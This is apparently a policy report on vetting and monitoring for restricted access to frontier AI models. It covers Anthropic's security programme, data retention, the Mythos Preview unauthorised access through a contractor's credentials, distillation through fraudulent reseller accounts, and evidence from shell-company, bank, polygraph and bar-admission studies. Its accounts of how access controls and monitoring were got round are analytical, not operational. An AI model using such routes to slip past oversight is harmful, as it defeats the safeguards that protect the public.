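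A grantor can check some of the conditions that a user attests to, as Anthropic does with API keys. Anthropic's instructions are inconsistent, as the application requires the firm to replace its keys every seven days, while the setup guide for Anthropic's developer platform requires Red Team members to turn them off. Whichever rule applies, the platform displays the setting and keeps the firm's access inactive until the setting meets the requirement. Anthropic can check the keys because they are part of its own system, but it has no comparable view of the firm's laptops.

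If Anthropic approves the application, the firm can test its own systems but not its clients'. Client work needs a second approval, usually as a managed service, and the target for that approval is about a week. In a managed service, the firm's staff run Claude and review the results. Clients receive the finished work and never give the model instructions, as with Claude Security. Anthropic argued in August that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm.

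The firm can add only members of the team it named in its application. On the developer platform, every administrator takes up one of the 75 places. If the firm exceeds that limit, which is unlikely for an eight-person company, all its workspaces lose access until it is back to 75 or fewer.

The application does not show that the firm's next client will own the systems it asks the firm to attack. Anthropic can rely only on the firm's agreement to do authorised work.

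The application therefore requires the firm to show its identity, competence and institutional standing, and to accept certain duties. The reviewer can only infer the firm's values. A firm with a year of trading, qualified staff and satisfied clients has something to lose, and most firms like that are honest. But this evidence shows the reviewer that the firm resembles trustworthy ones, and very little about what its staff want. Reviewers can make the same kind of inference under OpenAI's biology conditions, using a laboratory's mission and internal rules instead of a testing firm's clients and certificates.

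There is a reasonable defence of relying on institutions in this way. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to biological AI, notes that research institutions already vet their scientists through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews. A manager who has worked beside someone for five years knows more about that person than an AI company could learn from a form. But the company benefits from that knowledge only if the institution has used it well, and the company cannot easily tell a careful institution from one that merely has good paperwork.

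### Monitoring and data retention

An application describes a firm on the day it applied. The firm may later hire someone dishonest, lose control of an account, or take on a client who lied about owning a server. Only monitoring after approval can provide evidence of any of this.

*Know Your Scientist* borrows its argument for monitoring from anti-money-laundering rules. Identity checks alone miss a customer whose conduct gradually worsens, and monitoring alone can raise an alarm that nobody can trace to a person. The proposal therefore starts with verified researchers whose institutions answer for them, then adds two layers of monitoring, one that screens the model's outputs and one that looks for suspicious patterns of behaviour over time.

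The reason for keeping data is to find patterns across requests. A filter that checks each request as it arrives can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps, but a reviewer who can read the previous three weeks of requests is more likely to recognise it. The reviewer can also use stored requests to clear an honest tester, whose exploit may look alarming without the conversation that led up to it.

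Anthropic keeps data from the Mythos models for 30 days by default. The security programme also requires, by default, that people be able to review what the automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support such reviews, so for now Anthropic admits Bedrock customers to the programme only if they have an exemption from data retention. Even a customer with strong credentials cannot join through Bedrock without one.

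Thirty days of storage burdens customers with confidential work. A penetration tester's requests may contain a client's source code, a map of its network and a list of unfixed flaws. A drug company's may contain compounds it has not yet patented. Storage creates another copy of this material, which someone could steal, and the customer may have promised its own clients that no outside company would keep one. Many businesses therefore want zero data retention, under which the AI company does not store their requests or the model's answers.

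Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and customers objected, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the research company Forrester announced advice it had prepared for clients on discussing the launch with their boards.

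Anthropic responded in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the requests and answers in its own systems, and Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on them there. Anthropic said this can protect customers as effectively as zero retention while still letting it police misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The arrangement removes the extra copy on Anthropic's servers, but it may make investigations harder because the suspect would hold the record of what they did.

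Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not yet generally available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Until it is, Anthropic lets eligible members of the security programme keep zero retention if they already had it. So some of the least restricted users also leave the least evidence of what they asked. OpenAI also treats approval and zero retention as separate matters. An organisation with zero retention must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber through its own software.

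Even if the eight-person testing firm qualified for Anthropic's exemption, it would not benefit much, because Anthropic allows zero retention only for internal use, such as work on a member's own code and systems. The firm's most sensitive requests are about other people's systems, and it would have to tell its clients that Anthropic may keep a copy of those requests.

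## Do identity checks keep out the people they are meant to stop?

Identity checks fail in three ways. A grantor may accept a false identity. An outsider may use a real identity that its owner has lent, sold or lost to a thief. Or the grantor may correctly approve an honest organisation, but an employee or contractor then lets someone else in. AI companies ran into all three problems in 2026 but have published little about how often they occur. The best measurements come from older schemes, in which banks, company-formation agents and DNA suppliers check their customers.

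### The Mythos Preview breach

Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, but outsiders were using the model on the day it launched. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the users belonged to a small private online forum and got in with the credentials of one user who worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that they had kept using the model since launch day and still had access when Bloomberg published.

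Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity work, so the breach may have done no direct harm. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems.

Stricter vetting of Project Glasswing's members would not have prevented this. The contractor's employee was apparently a real person with genuine credentials, and worked for a company that was helping Anthropic rather than applying for access. A grantor therefore has to hold its own suppliers to conditions at least as strict as those it sets for applicants. Monitoring also failed to end the group's access during those two weeks.

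### Fraudulent accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of getting around this rule to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude.

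Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers that control large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

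Each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges. Anthropic recognised the campaigns from patterns across many accounts. A reviewer looking at one application, or even one customer's requests, could easily have missed those patterns.

These accounts gave access to models on general sale, so the figures do not measure how well trusted access programmes work. But Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Applicants on each of these routes claim a particular status. Security research is also the field that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now serves.

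Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

### Stolen and resold access

Someone who cannot open an account can buy access to one. In September 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that an underground economy in AI access was growing. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), Google's researchers had found criminals selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription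 would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the first account.

Part of this trade uses logins stolen from real customers, whose identities may have passed every check. Other sellers work fairly openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to American models. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to pursue such resellers.

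Resold access now contributes to attacks. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking software is widely available and works with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An attacker who loses a resold account can therefore switch to an open model, which limits how many of these attacks better identity checks could prevent. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability.

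### Testing the sellers of shell companies

A shell company exists in law but has no real business. Most are legitimate, but criminals also use them to hold and move money. If the firm that set up the company never identified the customer, investigators may be unable to find the owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets global standards against money laundering, therefore requires countries to ensure that the authorities can identify the real owners. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask their customers for identity documents.

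*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes a test of whether these firms do so. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. In each email they asked what a company would cost, and in nearly all they asked which identity documents the firm required. They assigned different versions of the email at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

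In the baseline version, the customer came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In a second version, the customer came from a highly corrupt country and worked in government procurement. In a third, the customer was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money for confidentiality. A firm counted as fully compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

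Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no documents. The researchers also calculated how many firms, on average, a customer would have to approach to be offered a company without showing any identification. This is 1 divided by the share of approaches that produce such an offer, so a share of 8.4% means about 12 firms.

| Customer or group of firms | Average approaches needed |
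|---|---|
| Baseline customer, international sample | 11.5 |
| Customer with signs of corruption, international sample | 11.3 |
| Customer with signs of terrorist financing, international sample | 18.5 |
| Firms in rich countries | 7.8 |
| Firms in developing countries | 12 |
| Firms in tax havens | 25.2 |
| Baseline customer, American sample | 9 |
| Customer who mentions enforcement by the US tax authority, American sample | 13.2 |

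Signs of corruption made almost no difference to how easily a customer could get an untraceable company. Firms asked customers with these signs for certified documents slightly less often than they asked the baseline customer. Firms were more cautious with possible terrorists, mostly in that they didn't reply to them.

About half of the international emails received no answer, but most of the firms that never replied were probably not screening out suspicious customers. When the researchers sent these firms a harmless enquiry, 91% of those in the international sample ignored that too. However, the researchers never bought a company, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale.

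Enforcement seems to have mattered more than knowledge of the rules. Telling firms about the FATF standard had little effect, but American firms were less likely to offer an anonymous company when the customer mentioned enforcement by the tax authority. Tax havens, which had faced years of foreign pressure to tighten their rules, complied much more often than rich countries. Several countries that regulate company-formation firms had near-perfect compliance. In the American sample, where the firms were largely unregulated, only 10 of 1,722 asked for certified identification.

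A customer who can keep trying is also much more likely to succeed than the rate for a single attempt suggests. If each attempt succeeds 8.4% of the time and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.084)ⁿ, which is 16% for two attempts, 58% for ten and 83% for twenty. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, granting access to those who passed did more good than harm only if the malicious applicant's chance of passing was below 9%. A check with an 8.4% failure rate would meet that standard if the applicant could try only once, but not if they could try twice.

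An AI company can keep a record of the people it refuses, but they can still apply to other companies. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation campaigns with other developers and cloud providers. If companies also shared information about rejected applicants, repeated attempts would be harder, but one company's mistaken refusal would also hurt the person's chances at others.

### A decade of stricter rules

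*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the shell-company experiment in 2020 and 2021, with over 5,400 approaches. The share that produced an offer with no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6% and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the small increase in anonymous offers may not reflect a real change. Still, the figures show no clear improvement, although the FATF had revised its standards between the rounds.

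Several governments had also set up public registers of companies' real owners. These relied on attestation. The law required owners to declare themselves, but nobody demanded proof, and the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

Findley and colleagues compared the results of the first experiment with a database of financial regulation and found that firms tended to comply more in places with stricter laws. But differences in the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. Compliance in the United States was far lower than expected from its laws.

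Banks, which are more closely regulated than most company-formation firms, reacted only weakly to risk. In *Banking Bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2025) used a dozen companies in different countries to send over 15,000 account requests to about 5,000 banks. Banks were slightly less willing to deal with companies from riskier countries. The promise of more business had no measurable effect, so greed does not explain the weak response. The researchers think the response fits better with organisations following set routines.

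Regulators have reached harsher conclusions. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) cites a 2011 survey in which the British regulator found that over half of banks had skipped required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some explained that a customer came "from a respectable family". In 2019 the FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, spoke of a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks, and complained that checking had become a box-ticking exercise.

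AI companies have some advantages over these businesses. For example, an AI company that hosts its model can monitor how customers use it, whereas a company-formation firm may never hear from a customer again. But AI companies also collect fees from the people they vet, and their application forms contain many checkboxes.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA screen both customers and orders to keep dangerous genetic material from people who might misuse it. In a test that researchers reported in May 2024, this screening failed to stop an order related to a controlled virus at 36 of 38 companies, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

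An industry consortium called the test misleading. It said that its members had screened both the orders and the customer correctly, and that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If the suppliers did know this, the test is weaker evidence of how they would treat a stranger, and a malicious employee of a prominent laboratory could benefit from the same trust.

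### Matching remedies to failures

A remedy that works against one failure may do nothing about another.

| Failure | Case | Remedies that help | Remedy that does little |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grantor accepts a false identity | Fraudulent Claude accounts | Confirming documents with whoever issued them; looking for accounts under common control | Stronger sign-in |
| An outsider uses a stolen identity | Stolen logins for sale | Physical security keys; company-managed devices; alerts for unusual use | More documents at application |
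| The owner lends or sells a real identity | A member who shares an account | Monitoring; penalties for the owner | Checking that the owner's passport is genuine |
| An approved organisation or supplier has a careless or dishonest insider | Mythos Preview | Access only for staff who need it; the same rules for contractors; monitoring | Checking the company's registration |

Theft and lending both involve a real identity, but they need separate treatment. A physical security key stops a thief who has only a password, but a willing owner can hand over the key or type the requests for someone else. A live photo has the same weakness, since it proves only who was in front of the camera on the day of the application. To deter lending, the grantor has to impose consequences on the owner, as OpenAI tries to do by making approved organisations bear certain costs of misuse.

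Monitoring can help with every failure in the table, because an impostor, a thief and a dishonest employee may all use the model in ways that don't fit the approved purpose.

### Do imperfect checks still help?

Defenders of identity checks can accept all of this and reply that a check doesn't have to stop everyone. It may still make abuse more expensive, delay it, and leave a trail for investigators.

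The evidence is strongest for the value of a trail that links accounts to people. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But Anthropic found these links through data about requests and infrastructure, so they are better evidence for keeping logs than for collecting passports.

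The identity document may be the only trail a shell company leaves. One firm assured the researchers that it could not give out customers' information because it never collected any. In June 2026, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping by DNA suppliers. Their *Open Letter* (2026), published by GEN and also carried by HEAL Security, argues that records let investigators trace orders that get past screening, and that knowing this deters misuse. This is plausible, but the letter does not measure the deterrent effect.

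The evidence is mixed on how much money and effort it takes to get around identity checks. A customer had to approach three times as many firms in tax havens as in rich countries to get an anonymous company, but each approach took only an email. Criminals can buy stolen AI accounts for far less than honest customers pay, which Hultquist said gives attackers an economic advantage over defenders. But anyone can buy those tools legally, so the discounts don't show how much a vetting programme adds to an attacker's costs. The black-market price of an account with Red Team Access would be better evidence.

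The claim that checks slow abuse has less support. The forum members reached Mythos Preview on its first day. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. But these were people with inside access or companies with money. Identity checks probably work best against people with neither, and people who give up at the application form don't appear in these accounts.

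### Error rates

No trusted access programme has published how often it wrongly approves or wrongly refuses people. Without both rates, outsiders cannot calculate whether a programme does more good than harm. Counts of banned accounts are not a substitute for these rates. Anthropic found 24,000 fraudulent accounts, for example, but nobody knows how many it missed.

A company could estimate wrongful refusals by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of rejected applications. Wrongful approvals are harder to measure. One method, based on the shell-company experiment, is to send in fictitious applicants and count how many get through. But Findley and colleagues stopped before signing anything, because signing legal documents in false names would have been a crime. Testing a programme that requires government ID would probably need the government's help. Testing for lent accounts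 would be easier, since an approved organisation could agree to let one of its staff share a login and see how long the AI company took to notice.

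## Can good values be demonstrated, or only identity and conduct?

A grantor could identify every applicant correctly and still not know what any of them intended to do. The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, an American scientist, for posting anthrax to news organisations and two senators in 2001. When the letters were posted, he had worked for the Army for 21 years, under his own name and with a security clearance.

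AI companies barely try to judge values in their vetting programmes, but other institutions have tried for decades. American bar examiners decide whether law graduates have the character to practise. Security agencies look for spies among their own staff, and armies have psychologists assess recruits. If these methods worked well, AI companies could copy them, and so could anyone who wanted to make cognitive enhancement depend on moral enhancement.

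### References, interviews and tests

The virologist who wants detailed answers about pathogens could start by offering references. *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)* (Levin, 2023) revisits a 1985 study in which the legal scholar Deborah Rhode interviewed bar examiners across the United States. Virtually every applicant could produce references, so references were little help in telling them apart. Most examiners told Rhode that comments from employers helped "only rarely" or "virtually never".

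The result of an interview depends heavily on the interviewer. Bar examiners expect applicants with a criminal past to show remorse. Judges assess remorse more often than bar examiners do, but even judges disagree about whether certain behaviour shows remorse or a lack of it.

Interviewers can also penalise honesty. Levin describes Abby Padlock, whom police arrested in 2015 as she and a friend tried to drive 114 pounds of marijuana to Wisconsin. Padlock later trained as a lawyer. At her hearing, a member of the state's bar examining board asked her a direct question, and she disclosed an earlier drug deal that nobody had prosecuted. The board counted this against her and refused to admit her. Wisconsin's supreme court reversed the decision, noting that expecting such disclosures puts honest applicants at a disadvantage.

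Some employers use standardised integrity tests, which draw on personality traits such as conscientiousness. These tests predict misconduct at work only modestly, and people can give false answers to appear honest. Misconduct also depends on the workplace and the temptation someone faces, which a personality test doesn't measure.

*Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally* (Lilja-Lolax, Alm and Annell, 2026) examined a broader kind of assessment. It compared 650 people who had volunteered for Swedish military training between 2010 and 2017, passed basic security screening, and later faced a security investigation that led to a formal decision about their access with groups who had no such decision on record. Interviewers' ratings of psychological functioning were not significantly associated with later investigations. Each step up a three-point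 rating of suitability for command was associated with 25% to 34% lower odds of an investigation, but this association mostly disappeared after adjustment for age, sex and cognitive ability.

The Swedish interviewers were judging fitness for service, so a test designed to find security risks might do better. But in 361 of the 650 cases, the problem first arose after the assessment, on average about four years later. For those people, even a perfect test of their state on the day could have detected at most a tendency.

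### The base-rate problem

Tests of character are especially unreliable when the people they are meant to find are very rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that includes 10 spies. A polygraph records physical responses, such as heart rate, while an examiner asks questions. The examiner must then choose how strong a response counts as failing.

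| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

At the first setting, the test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails 16% of the innocent employees. Because there are 999 innocent employees for every spy, nearly everyone who fails is innocent. For spies to make up half of those who fail, the test could wrongly fail only 8 of the 9,990 innocent employees, an error rate about 200 times lower.

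The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a test for rare offenders.

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 999 would each do one unit of good and one would do 10,000 units of harm. With the polygraph's error rates at the first setting, about 839 honest applicants would pass, and the malicious one would have a 20% chance of passing, for an expected harm of 2,000 units. At the second setting, about 995 honest applicants would pass, but the expected harm would rise to 8,000 units. Refusing everyone would be better than relying on the polygraph at either setting.

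The National Research Council assumed a more accurate test than the research supports. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the examinee knows exactly what the question refers to. Screening questions are vaguer, and spies have the motive and resources to learn how to control their responses.

The council recommended that agencies treat a failed test as, at most, a reason to investigate further. Doctors often use imperfect screening tests this way, but they usually have a more accurate second test, and no such test exists for spying. The council did think polygraphs might deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions because people believe they work, but officials who share that belief may relax other precautions.

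### Connecticut's lawyers

Past conduct looks like firmer evidence than a physical response or an interviewer's impression. *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (Levin, Zozula and Siegelman, 2015) tested how well it predicts misconduct by comparing what 1,343 applicants to the Connecticut bar had disclosed with their later disciplinary records. The applicants were admitted between 1989 and 1992, and the study followed them until 2009. The sample consisted of 145 lawyers who had been disciplined and 1,198 who had not.

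Levin's earlier article *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (2014) gives the differences between the two groups at the time they applied.

| Disclosed on application | Later disciplined | Never disciplined |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue credit accounts | 23.8% | 7.2% |
| Suspended driving licence | 13.1% | 5.4% |
| Criminal conviction | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Psychological diagnosis or treatment | 4.1% | 1.9% |

These differences are large, but they help little in deciding whom to admit. According to LSAC's *Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, a summary of the research, the authorities disciplined only about 2.5% of the 6,159 lawyers admitted in those years. A fact that doubles an applicant's risk therefore raises it to about 5%. If the sample's percentages hold for everyone admitted, a rule against overdue credit accounts would have excluded about 36 lawyers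 who were later disciplined and roughly 430 who never were.

The researchers also combined all the admissions data in a statistical model, which correctly identified only two of the 145 disciplined lawyers. This was partly because they counted the model as predicting discipline only when its estimated probability was above 50%. A lower cut-off would have identified more of the disciplined lawyers but raised more false alarms, as with the polygraph.

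Even the associations that exist may have little to do with character. Lawyers who work alone or in small firms receive over 90% of discipline, though they make up less than half of the profession. Graduates from poorer backgrounds are more likely to have debts, and may also be more likely to end up in such firms. Debt may therefore predict where someone will work rather than how honest they are.

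The study tested only what the examiners knew, which was sometimes incomplete. None of the disclosures mentioned discipline for cheating at university, although surveys suggest that cheating is common. Fuller histories might predict misconduct better. But the complaint that led to discipline came an average of 10.7 years after admission, and disciplined lawyers often report depression, heavy drinking or a family or financial crisis, which may have begun long after they applied.

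### The Ivins panel

Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him over the anthrax letters, which had killed five people and sickened at least 17 others. A federal judge later authorised a nine-member panel to study his psychiatric records and draw lessons for preventing future attacks. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011), the panel found the FBI's case persuasive and concluded that Ivins's psychiatric history should have disqualified him from the clearance he needed to join the Army's biodefence centre in 1980.

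Ivins had sought treatment as early as 1978. The Washington Times (2011) reported that he left his illness off medical forms and that officials failed to look into behaviour that should have worried them. *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (Ryan, 2011) quotes the panel's finding that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record and accessible to personnel had it been pursued".

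This is good evidence that the Army did not use information it could have obtained, but weaker evidence that better vetting can identify future attackers. The panel examined only one man, after the FBI had named him as the culprit. Its conclusion does not show how many other scientists had similar histories and harmed nobody. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believed that a profile of a typical bioterrorist exists.

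Ivins's guilt is also less certain than if he had been convicted. The Associated Press (2011) reported that a scientific committee separate from the panel found the laboratory evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion but "not as definitive as stated". The panel's chairman was a longtime FBI consultant, and some of Ivins's colleagues maintained that Ivins was innocent. The chairman replied that Ivins had hidden his obsessions from them. According to the panel, Ivins juggled at parties and played the keyboard at church while secretly stalking women and breaking into the offices of a student sorority.

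If the panel is right, references from Ivins's colleagues would have been sincere but mistaken. A criminal records check would probably have missed the break-ins, because he hadn't been caught. The FBI, which has far greater powers than any AI company, focused for months on another former scientist from the same centre, Steven Hatfill, who later received a settlement worth $4.6 million.

Asking everyone for psychiatric records would have its own drawbacks. Many American states ask would-be lawyers about their mental health, and Levin says this deters some law students from seeking treatment. If a laboratory did the same, its most troubled staff might go without help and so have no records for anyone to find.

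### Signals and bonds

A grantor can also ask applicants to do something that takes effort or money, in the hope that only well-meaning people will find it worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence set out the standard model of this in 1973, using education as his example. Employers cannot directly see how productive a job applicant will be. If studying is easier for productive people, employers can use a degree to identify them, even if the course taught them nothing useful.

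Let B be what access is worth to an applicant. A condition separates well-meaning applicants from ill-meaning ones if the burden of meeting it is less than B for the first group and more than B for the second. If the burden is less than B for both groups, both apply, and the condition doesn't distinguish them. If it is more than B for both, nobody applies.

A requirement can therefore demonstrate good values only if it is harder for people with bad intentions to meet. A difficult security exam is easier for a competent tester than for an incompetent one, so passing it is a signal of competence. But a competent criminal can pass it as easily as an equally competent honest tester.

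A bond comes closer to meeting Spence's condition. Suppose a year's access is worth $50,000 to an honest testing firm and the same to an ordinary criminal. The grantor takes a $200,000 deposit and returns it after a year unless it finds a breach. Tying up the money costs either applicant 5%, or $10,000. The grantor wrongly keeps the deposits of 1% of honest firms, which adds $2,000 to each honest firm's expected cost. If it catches half of the criminals, that adds $100,000 to each criminal's expected cost.

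| Applicant | Value of access | Expected cost of the bond | Worth applying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest firm | $50,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Criminal with a 50% chance of getting caught | $50,000 | $110,000 | No |
| Criminal with a 10% chance of getting caught | $50,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| State-backed group with a 50% chance of getting caught | $5 million | $110,000 | Yes |

If the grantor has a 50% chance of catching a criminal, any bond between about $91,000 and $833,000 would keep out the criminal and still attract the honest firm. If the grantor catches only one criminal in ten, however, the $200,000 bond no longer deters criminals. And if it confiscates deposits from honest firms as often as from criminals, no bond of any size can separate the two.

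Even with good monitoring, a bond fails against a rich attacker or a state, because access is worth much more to them than to an honest applicant. To deter the state-backed group in the table, the grantor would have to demand a bond of more than $9 million. That would give the honest firm an expected cost of about $545,000, over ten times what access is worth to it. With these detection and error rates, if access is worth more than about nine times as much to the attacker as to the honest applicant, no bond can deter the attacker without costing the honest applicant more than access is worth.

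The model also assumes that applicants can raise the money, but a testing firm with eight employees may not have $200,000 to spare. A large bond would partly select for wealth. It would also do little to stop someone who expected to die or go to prison and no longer cared about money. Even when a bond works, it shows only that the applicant does not expect to lose the deposit. A selfish firm with no plans to break the rules would post it as readily as a public-spirited one.

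Agreeing to monitoring may be a better signal than paying money, because the burden depends more directly on what the applicant plans to do. An attacker risks exposure, while an honest tester loses some privacy. But monitoring can also be a heavy burden for honest firms with confidential client work, and an attacker using a stolen account risks exposing someone else.

### Trust built by observed conduct

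A grantor can assess someone's values over time rather than in one test, by starting with limited access, watching what the person does, and extending access as the record grows. Nearly half of American bar jurisdictions do something similar through conditional admission, in which regulators monitor certain new lawyers for a period while they practise. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens also combine initial screening with monitoring throughout employment, according to *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*.

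Some evidence suggests that conduct under observation predicts later behaviour. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 doctors disciplined by American medical boards with 469 graduates of the same three medical schools who had not been disciplined. Doctors with a record of unprofessional behaviour at medical school had three times the odds of later discipline. The odds were 8.5 times as high for those whose student files repeatedly described irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinic, though the small numbers make that estimate very imprecise.

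These records came largely from people who had watched the students at work, often in conditions close to those of the job. But few doctors are disciplined, so most students with a poor record never will be. A medical board would therefore have better grounds for closely watching a doctor with a poor student record than for refusing a licence. Gradual trust generally has this advantage, because weak evidence can justify a delay or closer supervision even when it cannot justify exclusion.

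Repetition can also make weak evidence strong. Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious, and each malicious user has a 20% chance every month of doing something the grantor notices, while honest users never do. The chance that a malicious user still has a clean record after n months is 0.8ⁿ, or about 11% after ten months and 1% after twenty. Among users with clean records, about one in 9,300 would be malicious after ten months, and one in 87,000 after twenty. By comparison, among employees who passed the polygraph at its more sensitive setting, about one in 4,200 was a spy.

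The calculation assumes malicious users keep taking risks. A patient attacker can follow every rule until the access is worth abusing, so the monthly chance of detection is zero until then. If all the malicious users do this, they still make up one in 1,000 users after twenty months, while the grantor believes the figure is one in 87,000 and gives them more access. An intelligence agency with salaried staff can wait more easily than a criminal who needs money soon.

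Ordinary self-interest can produce the same pattern without any plan. Suppose good standing is worth $50,000 a year to a user for the next ten years. If the user cares only about money and expects any abuse to end their access, they would turn down $100,000 to misuse the model but accept $5 million. Years of good conduct show that no temptation so far has been large enough, but they reveal little about how the user would respond to a much larger one.

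Grantors can reduce this problem by raising access in small steps, so that each new temptation is only slightly larger than those the user has already resisted, and by continuing to monitor people they have trusted for years. However, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* warns that staff who feel watched may stop reporting mistakes and concerns. Small steps suit security testing, where a grantor can let a firm test its own systems first, then its clients', and power grids last. They are much less useful where a single answer could help someone start a pandemic, because no smaller temptation is comparable.

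## Should cognitive enhancement depend on moral enhancement?

If nobody can reliably test whether applicants have good values, a grantor might try to improve their values instead. Philosophers have debated this idea since 2008 in connection with cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or genetic change to improve a healthy person's memory, attention or reasoning. Ingmar Persson of the University of Gothenburg and Julian Savulescu of the University of Oxford argued that cognitive enhancement would be dangerous without moral enhancement, which means strengthening people's disposition to act well.

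### The argument of 2008

Their paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, makes five main claims, which the bioethicist Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes before attacking them. In substance they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress makes it increasingly possible for small groups, or even one person, to harm millions, for example with biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this progress up.
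3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to cause such harm, a population as large as humanity's is bound to include some of them, unless moral enhancement is extensive.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Faster scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, until someone finds effective moral enhancement and people use it.

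The words "in one respect" leave open whether the benefits outweigh the danger. But elsewhere in the paper, Persson and Savulescu called the added risk unacceptable and wrote that eliminating it would require morally enhancing everyone. They had biomedical methods in mind as well as education. They wrote that if safe methods ever existed, using them should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water". Gibson (2020) examines this passage at length in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*.

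This differs from ordinary conditional access because the condition applies to the whole population. A person of proven good character would still add to the danger by speeding up science, since someone else could misuse the results.

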